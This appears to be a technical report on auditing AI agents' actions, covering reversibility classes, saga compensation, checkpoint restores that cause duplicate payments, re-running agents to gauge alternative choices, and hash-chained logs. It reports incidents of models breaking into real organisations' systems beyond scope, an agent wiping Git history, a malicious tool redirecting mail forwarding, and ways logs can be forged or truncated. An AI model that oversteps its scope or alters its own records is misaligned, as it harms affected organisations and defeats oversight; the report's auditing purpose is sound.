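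A dated table entry with a successful test is decent evidence that the office could have reversed an action at 16:00. But GoEX can also wait until the user wants to reverse something before asking the model for an undo command, and an entry made the next day doesn't show that anyone had the command on the day of the action. The test is also easier than a real reversal, because nobody else is using the imitation database.

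Some actions can't be undone, so GoEX limits the agent's access to them. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. The relevant evidence is then the agent's permissions, because there is no undo command to look for.

### Compensating in reverse order

Compensation means offsetting an earlier action with a further one, such as a refund, without erasing it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply a method that Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987 under the name "saga". A saga divides a long task into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$. Each step commits separately and has its own compensating action, $C_1, \dots, C_n$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse:

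$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_{j-1}, \; C_{j-1}, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

In their example, an agent books a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight. It works backwards because the later bookings depend on the earlier ones. If the three cancellations cost $30, $60 and $200, the traveller has no bookings and has lost $290. The same seats may also be gone if she tries again.

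SagaLLM's journal is unusually detailed for an option audit, recording the alternatives the model considered, its reasons, the inverse of each step, and the conditions for compensation to work. In the trip example, the system also keeps booking references and cancellation deadlines, so a reviewer can work out when the option to cancel expired. The planner proposes several itineraries with estimated costs before the user chooses one, which gives the reviewer specific alternatives to check. Chang and Geng's experiments used planning problems, such as coordinating a family's Thanksgiving dinner, so they don't show how often real cancellations succeed.

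Atomix also compensates in reverse order when it aborts a transaction, and it labels the result for each effect. "Clean" means the compensation worked, and "leaked" means an irreversible effect happened before the decision to abort. "Unresolved" covers failed compensations and leftovers such as a cancellation fee. These labels are more useful to a reviewer than a single "rolled back" entry. Even a clean result may hide a loss, because the hotel could have turned away another guest while the booking stood.

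Recovery is far from certain even with good tools. In a stress test where 30% of tool calls failed, Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks cleanly. Rerunning from checkpoints completed 16, and the other methods completed at most two.

The four systems leave different evidence.

| System | Useful entries in its records | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GoEX | Undo commands and whether they worked | Whether a known way to reverse the action existed |
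| SagaLLM | Alternatives, dependencies, conditions for compensation | What else the agent considered, and how long anyone could cancel |
| Atomix | Resources read, class of each effect, result of any compensation | What the agent relied on, and what the clean-up left behind |
| Cordon | Destination, authority, release status, links to earlier results | Whether someone could still have stopped the action |

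Atomix can record only calls that pass through its adapters, so the reviewer will need the bank's own records for a payment that a script made directly.

### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Many services detect repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique code that the client sends with each request. If the connection drops during a payment and the client repeats the request with the same key, the bank finds the key in its records and does not pay again. This works because an ordinary program reuses the key when it retries.

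A language model restored from a checkpoint may write a different request the second time. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes a payment and is then restored to an earlier checkpoint. With no record of the payment, the agent writes the request again with a new key, and the bank accepts it as a new payment. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

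To test this, Zheng and colleagues used Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate keys. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 trials without a restored checkpoint did. The experiment was small and used only one model, but the difference is too large to be a coincidence. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated calls or related problems in all of them. None of the frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

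Duplicates are hard to spot in an audit because each payment has its own reference and looks legitimate. A reviewer who counts references might conclude that the agent decided to pay Adams twice. To find the real cause, the reviewer has to match payments by recipient and amount, then check whether anyone restored the agent between the two.

Restoring an agent can also bring back a single-use approval that it has already used. In the same experiments, a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one, but a service without such a list accepted them. After such a reuse, the approval log would show one approved deletion and the action log would show two, so the reviewer has to compare the logs.

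As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would log every irreversible call with its arguments and the branch of the agent's history it belonged to. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If a new call had the same purpose as a logged one, ACRFence would return the earlier response without repeating the action. If the recipient had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch. The researchers had not implemented ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the comparison would be wrong. It might treat a second, intended payment to Adams as a repeat of the first.

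The harness, rather than the model, could create the keys and save each one before the call. This would help with simple retries, but after a restore the harness could reuse the old key only if it recognised a reworded request as the same payment.

### Recording before or after the action

A program can also stop between making a payment and recording it. *Safe to Resume?* tested whether the order of these two steps matters. It used two versions of each of 96 workflows with lasting outside effects, one that acted before saving the record and one that saved the record first. The researchers made the program fail between the two steps, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint.

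| Type of action | Workflows | Errors when the action came first | Errors when the record came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

If the payment comes first, Adams has her $50 but the agent's saved state shows the fee as unpaid, so the agent pays her again. If the record comes first, the saved state shows the fee as paid although the bank never received the request, so the agent never pays her.

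These figures show what happens when a failure comes at exactly the wrong moment, not how often that happens. In the paper's ordinary benchmark runs, restoring a checkpoint left an outside effect unrecorded in only 2.3% of cases, mainly because few tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

If an action happens before it is recorded, an auditor may miss a payment and conclude that the office still had $50 to spend. If the record is written first, the auditor may blame the agent for spending money that never left the account.

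A missing record can also hide an option that should no longer exist. In one of the paper's examples, an agent creates an access key for a cloud service but fails before saving the key's identifier. After the restore, it creates a second key and manages only that one. The first key still works for anyone who has it, but the agent has no record that would let it revoke the key.

The paper concludes that no ordering can solve the problem without help from outside the checkpoint, such as transactions, idempotency guarantees or durable records of effects. Two journal entries per action would help an audit, one written beforehand with the intention and one written afterward with the result. If only the first entry exists, the reviewer knows that the payment may or may not have happened and can ask the bank. If the journal were designed to hold only one entry per action, the reviewer might not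 know to check.

### Reversibility classes

Developers can also label tools in advance by how reversible their effects are. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes. The examples in the table apply their definitions to the office.

| Class | Meaning | Office example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading the list of interviewees | Act |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration is possible | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
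| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Booking a train ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to the drive | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Emailing Adams | Never act without explicit permission |

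An action is R1 only if it meets all three requirements for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to restore it, and no outside observer. The email to Adams fails the third as soon as she reads it, even if the office has a perfect copy of its mailbox from before the email was sent. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery to outsiders as R4, whether or not someone can delete the stored message.

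A call takes the class of its most serious effect, and the class can depend on the call's arguments. Any call the system doesn't recognise gets R4 by default. An R4 in a log can therefore mean either that the action was irreversible or that nobody had classified the tool, and a reviewer has to find out which.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that can change something are in R4, the irreversible class. The labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and the counts don't show how often agents use each tool.

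Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. For most, he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of his ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The largest disagreement seems to concern R1. The sample included all 31 tools with that label in the registry, but the review gave R1 to only two tools. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it, and others from mistakes in the AI's suggestions. The review was not independent and contained errors, so the 51% doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. The results do suggest that an auditor should check the reasons for an R1 label before accepting it.

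Simpler labels leave out more. The tools in the registry use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to AI systems, which lets developers add hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes for 481 tools, and 118 tools got a different class from the one in the registry. No combination of hints translates to R2, and 11 of the 13 R2 tools in the comparison were classed as R4. A reviewer with only the hints could easily miss that someone could have cancelled a booking for a fee.

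Zhai and colleagues classify actions differently. They use four classes and count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Under their scheme, the email to Adams would be in the same class as a ticket that the office can cancel for a fee. Neither scheme is wrong, but a reviewer who compares labels from two systems has to know how each system defines them.

### POLAR's reversibility score

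Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each planned action a score from 0 to 1. A person first writes down how to reverse each tool's effects and assigns a weight $w$, which expresses confidence in that entry. Before the agent acts, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and scores each step $u$:

- An exact inverse scores $w$. If the inverse works only under a certain condition, the step scores $w$ when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.
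- A compensation scores $w(1 - \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the estimated loss, such as a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible step or an outside side effect scores 0.

The score of the whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

Suppose the agent plans to update the office calendar and book a hotel for an interviewee. The calendar change has an exact inverse with a weight of 0.95. The hotel booking has a weight of 0.9 and an estimated loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The plan also scores 0.72, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so POLAR rejects it. If a cheaper cancellation policy reduced the loss to 0.1, the booking would score 0.81 and POLAR would allow the plan. Adding a confirmation email would reduce the plan's score to 0.

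Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequence as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery would work, and a score of 0.81 doesn't mean that cancellation has an 81% chance of success. The formula uses the weakest step's score and doesn't add up the fees, so ten hotel bookings would also score 0.81.

The undo sequence may be more useful to an auditor than the score, because the auditor can check each step. For the hotel, the auditor would check whether the agent had a cancellation tool and whether the hotel still accepted cancellations. POLAR's log of refusals also helps, because it identifies the step that caused each refusal.

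In tests with six models in three customer-service settings, POLAR raised the average task score in eight of 18 combinations. On airline bookings, it raised the scores of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but it often lowered the scores of stronger models. The task score measures whether the agent did its job, so these results don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

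### What the labels leave undecided

A label usually describes a tool under assumed conditions, which may differ from those of the action being audited. Suppose the bank lets the office cancel a payment for a fixed fee within an hour. Adams's payment is then R2 until 17:00 and R3 afterwards, when the office would need her to send the money back. The registry has an optional field for such time limits, but a reviewer still needs to know when the payment went out and when somebody noticed the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi's recovery experiments with files, databases and browsers also show that the same undo procedure can work in one situation and fail in another.

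Their classes describe a call that succeeds as requested. They don't cover tool malfunctions, so a payment that timed out halfway could be harder to reverse than its label suggests.

R2 requires the result of the compensation to be acceptable to the person or organisation the agent acts for. If the office cancels an interviewee's hotel room and gets most of its money back, the office may be satisfied, but the interviewee may have nowhere to sleep. An audit that also covers her options can't rely on a class that reflects only the office's view.

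A label also doesn't show what else the agent could have done. If the log shows R2 beside the hotel booking, a reviewer still has to find out whether the agent could have booked a room with free cancellation or waited until the interviewee had confirmed the date.

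## Restoring and re-running a past state

A reversibility label records what someone expected to be able to undo. A reviewer can test that expectation by restoring a snapshot, either to inspect the old state or to rerun the agent from it. Inspecting the old state is fairly safe, but rerunning the agent is harder because a snapshot restores only part of the environment the agent was working in.

Suppose that on Thursday the reviewer restores the office agent to 10:42 on Monday. The agent's conversation and the shared drive are from Monday, but the archive disk is still in its Thursday state. If a colleague filled the archive on Tuesday, the reviewer would be watching the agent in a situation that never existed. The agent may find no room in the archive and delete the recordings, although there was plenty of room on Monday.

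*Safe to Resume?* has a formula for this mixture. In simpler notation, restoring at time $t_r$ a snapshot from time $t_c$ produces

$$\hat X = \big(S_{\text{saved}}(t_c),\; S_{\text{unsaved}},\; W(t_r)\big).$$

Here $S_{\text{saved}}$ is the part of the agent's own system that the snapshot holds. $S_{\text{unsaved}}$ is the rest of that system, which may have changed since the snapshot or restarted from scratch. $W$ is the outside world, which stays in its present state.

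### What comes back in different products

The paper examines 12 systems and sorts them by the main thing they restore.

| Recovery boundary | Example | What comes back | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | LangGraph, a library for building agents | The conversation, intermediate results and the steps still to run | Files and running programs |
| Workspace | Cline | The project's files, the conversation, or both | Running programs, installed software, files elsewhere |
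| Whole machine | E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud machines | All the machine's files and the memory of its programs | Anything the harness stores outside the machine |

LangGraph saves its state after each "superstep", a round in which it runs every step that is due. When someone resumes from an earlier round, LangGraph keeps the results up to that point and reruns everything after it, including the tool calls. A reviewer who resumes from the round before the agent emptied the trash could therefore empty it again, unless they disconnect the live drive first.

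Cline lets the user choose what to restore. If a reviewer restored only the files, Monday's folder would be back, but the agent's conversation history would still show it as gone. E2B creates a new machine from the snapshot and leaves the original running, so a reviewer can start many copies from the same moment.

### Five ways a restored state can go wrong

*Safe to Resume?* identifies five kinds of failure that can follow a restore even when the software restores everything it is designed to restore. The researchers took 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests, 241 from TerminalBench and 106 from AgentBench. They ran each task in LangGraph, Cline, E2B, Hermes and CrewAI, another agent framework, for a total of 1,735 executions. In each execution, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and examined what followed. One execution could have several kinds of failure.

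| Failure | Plain example | Executions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | An agent notes that a settings file is valid. After a crash the note comes back, but the file reverts to an unchecked template. | 1,166 (67.2%) |
| Inconsistent saved parts | The conversation comes from after a successful test, and the program from before the repair that made it succeed. | 489 (28.2%) |
| Mismatch with the outside world | The agent gets back an old list of employees and sends confidential papers to someone who has left. | 198 (11.4%) |
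| Divergent re-run | A random selection of tests finds a fault the first time and misses it the second time. | 1,174 (67.7%) |
| Untracked external effect | An agent sends an email, returns to a moment before it did so, and has no record of the email. | 40 (2.3%) |

Differences in what each system restores explain much of the pattern. E2B had none of the first two failures because it saves files and memory together. LangGraph and CrewAI never restored parts that were inconsistent with each other, but they don't restore the workspace, and CrewAI was also missing internal state that mattered in 328 of its 347 executions. All 489 inconsistent states came from Hermes and Cline, which restore files and conversation separately or only partly together.

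E2B saves the whole machine, but 175 of 347 executions there still diverged in a way that could affect the task. The researchers re-ran each candidate only three times, so more attempts would probably have found more divergence.

The 2.3% rate of untracked external effects is low mainly because the tasks involved local files, databases and a simulated household. The detection method also missed about a tenth of these cases. An agent that sends payments and emails all day would probably have a much higher rate, given how often badly timed failures caused trouble in the paper's separate payment and message tests.

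One of the paper's attacks on Cline shows how a re-run can cause new harm. An agent created a forwarding rule on a test mailbox, then opened a real mailbox just to read it. A malicious tool caused an error, and the user restored the conversation to the moment before the agent created the rule. The mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so the agent created the rule there and the service began forwarding real messages. A reviewer should therefore run a restored agent against copies of services, even if the action was harmless the first time.

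Dates can also change the result of a re-run. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved states whose meaning depends on outside circumstances, and the most common was "now", with 222 uses. The office agent picked a folder that nobody had opened for fourteen months. If the reviewer re-runs it in the spring without setting the clock back, other folders may also have gone unopened for that long.

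### When restoring destroys later work

Restoring a past state on the live system can erase the work of people who had no part in the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that an agent had edited and that, in some cases, a colleague had edited afterwards. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's edits every time.

A three-way merge did better. It compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's change. This worked in all four tests where the colleague had edited a separate paragraph. In the four where both had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. So the office might be able to undo an agent's edit cleanly at noon but not at one o'clock, if a colleague has corrected the same sentence by then.

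The researchers also tested the standard way to undo a Git commit (a saved version of the files). It usually worked, but not when the commit completed a merge (the combining of two lines of work). In both tests of that case, the files and the branch returned to their earlier state, but the markers Git uses to track a merge in progress were lost. In another pair of tests, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. Stepping back by one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

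In a database test, an agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table along with that row. The database matched its original state exactly, so a reviewer who checked the recovery only by comparing the result with the old snapshot would miss the loss.

Waghmare and Sufi then closed browser tabs that contained unfinished drafts. The table shows what came back when they reopened the closed tab.

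| Where the draft was | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, unsaved | Whole draft | Whole draft | Nothing |
| Plain text box, page saves every change | Whole draft | Whole draft | Whole draft |
| Plain text box, page saves the first edit only | Whole draft | Whole draft | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, unsaved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Recovery also depended on how the page was reopened. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the closed tab restored all the text in an unsaved text box, but opening the page's address afresh restored none of it. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a log entry reading "closed tab" whether the user could have recovered her draft. The reviewer also needs to know the browser, the editor and what the user did next. These were small tests on a purpose-built page, and the researchers operated Safari differently from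 the other two browsers, so the browsers themselves may not explain every difference in the results.

### Re-running the agent to see what else it might have done

An action log records what an agent did once. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent in the same state might have acted differently. If a reviewer can restore that state faithfully, they can run the agent from it repeatedly to estimate how often it would act differently.

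A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, gives the minimum that a developer has to save for this: the full message history and snapshots of the files. For the office case, the reviewer could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the conversation and a copy of the drive to the moment just before the agent asked to delete the folder.
2. Use the same model version, instructions, tools and settings, with the clock set to Monday.
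3. Let the agent continue until it either asks to delete the folder or chooses something milder, such as archiving it or asking the manager.
4. Start again from the same moment, 20 times in all, and count the milder choices.

The restored conversation must contain nothing from after that moment. Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind, for example, gives a restored agent a summary of its earlier attempts to help it avoid repeating mistakes. An auditor would have to leave that summary out, because an agent that has read about the lost recordings is no longer in the position it was in on Monday.

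Suppose the agent chooses something milder in 6 of the 20 runs. The best estimate is 30%, but 20 runs is a small sample. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For $n$ runs and an observed share $\hat p$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If the agent chose a milder action in 6 of 20 re-runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 15% to 52%. The reviewer could say that the agent sometimes chose a milder action, but not whether it did so one time in seven or half the time. Estimating the rate to within about five percentage points would take roughly 320 runs.

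Anthropic used this method in September 2026 to investigate security tests in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. One internal research model had recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. When the investigators re-ran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original restraint may have been luck. If the true rate is 5.5%, a reviewer who did only 20 re-runs would have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the model back off.

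The result of a re-run also depends on where it starts, because what the agent has already done makes it more likely to continue. In another incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three more of its own turns followed the reminder.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a way to find when a run's outcome became more or less settled. The software goes back to each step in turn, has the model decide again, and lets the run continue, repeating this many times. Going back to an early step means the agent also remakes every later decision, so even an unimportant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome. For the office agent, this might be the step where it chose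 the interview folder, several calls before it emptied the trash. Shah tested the method on artificial examples with known answers, and it doesn't cover tools with real side effects.

### What the agent could do and what it tended to do

An option audit is meant to establish what the agent was able to do, but counting re-runs mainly measures what it tended to do. A single re-run in which the agent archives the recordings is strong evidence that it had that option, provided the copy enforces Monday's permissions and reproduces Monday's archive. Twenty re-runs without a milder choice are much weaker evidence that it lacked one. The Wilson interval for 0 of 20 still extends to 16%, and an agent that never chooses to archive a folder may have all the tools and permissions to do it.

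In one of Anthropic's incidents, the research model backed off in every re-run when investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. It could have stopped all along, but rarely did so unprompted. In another incident, by contrast, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a misconfigured harness didn't carry out the command. The model tried to abandon the task seven more times during the run, and also went on to break into another organisation's machine.

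The investigators also changed the research model's instructions to offer it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. It then gave up in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. This exit was not among the model's original options, so the result is better evidence about the options of the people who set up the test. They could have provided an exit, which would probably have prevented the break-in.

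### Trying out the milder action

A reviewer may already have a milder action in mind and want to know whether it would have worked. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, restore a failed run to the state before a chosen step, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. They also replay the original action from the same point five times, as a placebo. The score is the difference in success rates:

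$$\hat\rho = \frac{\text{successes after the new action}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes after the original action}}{5}.$$

If the office agent freed the space without losing anything in four of five runs after moving the recordings, and in one of five after its original request, the score would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Without the placebo, the reviewer would credit the new action with successes that the agent sometimes achieved anyway.

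The method works best when restarting a run usually produces the same outcome. Canale and Soulis dropped 40 of their 143 candidate runs because restarts too often turned failures into successes or successes into failures. Benchmark designers can leave such runs out, but an auditor has to examine the incident that happened, and may have to report that the effect of the milder action is unclear.

Their results are also a reason to be careful with hindsight. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing a failed run after reading all of it, but the weakest of five at intervening during a run. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower when intervening than when making repairs afterward. A milder action that seems obvious to a reviewer with the whole transcript may not have been obvious to the manager on Monday.

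### Checking that the restored state is faithful

All these estimates depend on restoring the right state, and matching snapshots are weaker evidence of that than they seem. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) worked with simulated tools that sometimes failed at random. They restored snapshots with identical digital fingerprints and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Five copies of each snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

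The snapshots had left out the original program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original. Comparing only the final results wouldn't have revealed the earlier differences, because the task's checker gave the same verdict every time. The researchers recommend that anyone who draws conclusions from re-runs first measure how often an unedited restored run agrees with the original, and publish the figure as a "replay certificate".

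How many runs count as faithful also depends on what the reviewer compares. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. When they required the printed text, the database changes and the checker's verdict all to match, they reproduced 42 runs, or 68 if they reset the random-number generator before each interaction. When they ignored the printed text, they reproduced 66 runs without the reset and 70 with it. Most of the text mismatches involved the expiry times of login tokens, which did not affect the databases.

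In four runs, conversely, the printed text and verdicts matched the originals, but rows in the phone app's database differed. The database would usually matter more for an option audit, since it determines what people could do next.

### Sampling, model versions and tool replies

Even with everything restored and the model in its least random mode, rounding differences can change the text it produces. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one cause. A shared server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the server does the arithmetic. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, controls the random draws but not the rounding.

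Engineers can remove this variation, but the server then handles less work. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), modified software from the company Thinking Machines Lab gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model but cut the amount of work the server could do by about 61.5%. A reviewer rarely needs identical outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the server's variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8. If the office agent was almost certain to delete the folder, reruns will show that despite rounding differences, and if the choice was close, the reviewer needs many runs anyway.

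A change of model is more serious. Companies update and withdraw the models they host, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats re-running a prompt a month later as a new experiment. Anthropic put nine models at the same point in one incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the incident, declined to go ahead in about 23% of re-runs, while Claude Opus 5 declined in all of them. An auditor with only Opus 5 would have concluded that the harmful step was very unlikely.

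*PACE* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of repetition. Its replay mode feeds the stored model outputs back in and checks that the rest of the system reacts the same way. A separate mode calls the model again and reports the result as a non-deterministic replication. Replay can confirm that the harness would have allowed a call at the time, but only the second mode can provide evidence about what the agent might have chosen instead.

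Anyone re-running an agent must also choose between live tools and frozen replies. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that running an agent against a live tool whose data has changed tests something different from running it against a frozen reply. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same reply to the same request, so any difference between runs comes from the model.

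Frozen replies exist only for calls the agent made, so if the agent makes a new call in a re-run, such as a request to move the recordings to the archive, the log contains no reply to it. Anthropic had a Claude model invent the missing replies, which lets a run continue but can't establish facts about the original system. For example, a simulated message that 210 GB has moved to the archive is no evidence that the archive had 210 GB free. The reviewer can count the request as a sign of what the agent tended to do, but has to check Monday's records to see whether the archive had enough space.

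Editing a recorded reply can also mislead a reviewer if the edit never reaches the agent. In *NovaFabric*'s experimental mode for testing alternatives, the re-run program receives a substituted model response, but a substituted tool reply changes only the saved output. A reviewer who changed the folder's last-opened date in this mode might conclude that the date made no difference, even though the agent never saw the new one.

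Privacy protection can also alter a re-run. *Chronicle* (2026) removes secrets and personal data before it saves a recording, which is sensible for interview files. But if a folder name originally included a well-known interviewee's name and the recording replaces it with a placeholder, the restored agent has less reason to hesitate. In Anthropic's re-runs, replacing the real company's name with a fictional one alone reduced the rate of backing off from 5.5% to zero.

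## Keeping the records intact, complete and long enough

A reviewer can restore or re-run Monday's state only if Monday's records still exist and nobody has altered them. An agent that can change a system can often change its history too. Git keeps a project's history in a folder inside the project, and in one of the accidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent destroyed that folder while trying to clear out a build. Hermes stores its snapshots under the user's home directory, according to Nous Research, so an agent that runs shell commands from the user's account could probably delete them with `rm`.

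A backup stored beside the data faces a more ordinary risk. If the office had backed up the recordings to the same shared drive, the backup would have been a very large folder that nobody opened, the kind of folder the agent was looking for.

### Putting the records out of the agent's reach

The agent's permissions should not cover the recorder (the program that writes the log or takes the snapshots), the store that holds the records, or deletion from that store. If the agent can stop the recorder, the log may end partway through the run. If it can write to the store, it can change an entry, and with only the right to delete, it can erase every record. One workable arrangement is a separate machine that accepts new records from the harness but doesn't let the harness's account edit or remove old ones. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' calls that also keeps the keys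 and policies off the agent's machine.

The rule is useful even if nobody expects the agent to hide anything, because the agent that wiped the Git history was only careless about where it ran a command. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of computer security, one of which is that a system that can't prevent a breach should at least record it reliably.

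It doesn't protect the records from the people who run the agent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an outsider still has to trust the operator if the operator also controls the log. This would matter in the office if the manager, whose instruction led to the deletion, also controlled the records.

### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a scale from 0 to 3.

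| Level | Protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | None | Anyone who can write to the log can change it unnoticed |
| 1, append-only | The software refuses to delete or reorder entries | Someone who gets around the software can alter an entry without leaving a trace in the log |
| 2, hash-chained | Each entry is mathematically tied to the one before | Someone can replace the whole log or cut off its end |
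| 3, signed | An outsider can check a digital signature on each entry or batch | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry |

Most agent software is near the bottom of this scale. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 had nothing of the kind. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

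### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, called its hash, and even a small change to the text produces a different hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous one. *aiAuthZ* computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $H$ is a standard hash function called SHA-256, and the bars mean that the software joins the parts together.

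SHA-256 is too long to work through by hand, so suppose the office uses a toy version. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of gigabytes in the entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. It starts from a value of 1 and ignores the entry numbers. Someone who wants the deletion to look smaller then changes 210 GB to 21 GB in entry 2.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
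|---|---|---|
| 1. List folders, 0 GB | 7 | 7 |
| 2. Delete interview folder, 210 GB | 65 | 70 |
| 3. Empty trash, 210 GB | 83 | 21 |

If the forger changes only the text, a reviewer who recomputes the chain gets 70 for entry 2, but the log still shows 65. If the forger also replaces the 65 with 70, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the reviewer gets 21 and the log shows 83. Replacing the 83 with 21 makes the chain consistent again, and the reviewer can then detect the forgery only if someone else kept a copy of the original last hash, 83.

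Someone could change 210 GB to 307 GB in the toy version without changing any hash, but finding an edit like that is infeasible in practice with SHA-256.

Removing entries from the end is simpler than rewriting the chain. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without entry 3, so the forger could delete entry 3 to hide that the trash was emptied. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports this weakness in a test of its own log. The check detected changes to an entry's time, tool, model, identity and arguments, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

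The usual remedy is anchoring, which means sending the latest hash at intervals to a service that the operator doesn't control. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take instructions from language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action when the risk is high, and at the end of each mission in a simulator. The longer the interval, the more recent entries someone could delete or change without being detected immediately. If the office anchored its log on the hour, someone could rewrite the entries from 10:42 before 11:00.

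None of these techniques is new. *NovaFabric* traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and similar logs now protect the certificates that websites use.

### What an intact log can leave out

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them, but not that they were true at the time or that the recorder wrote down everything. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to the log of the coding tool aider and then making the tool write false records. In 14 runs the tool left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

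They also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Calls were missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. This is a serious loss for an option audit, because the missing calls are actions the model had proposed, possibly including a milder one, and the rejection shows why it didn't take them.

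Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered logs.

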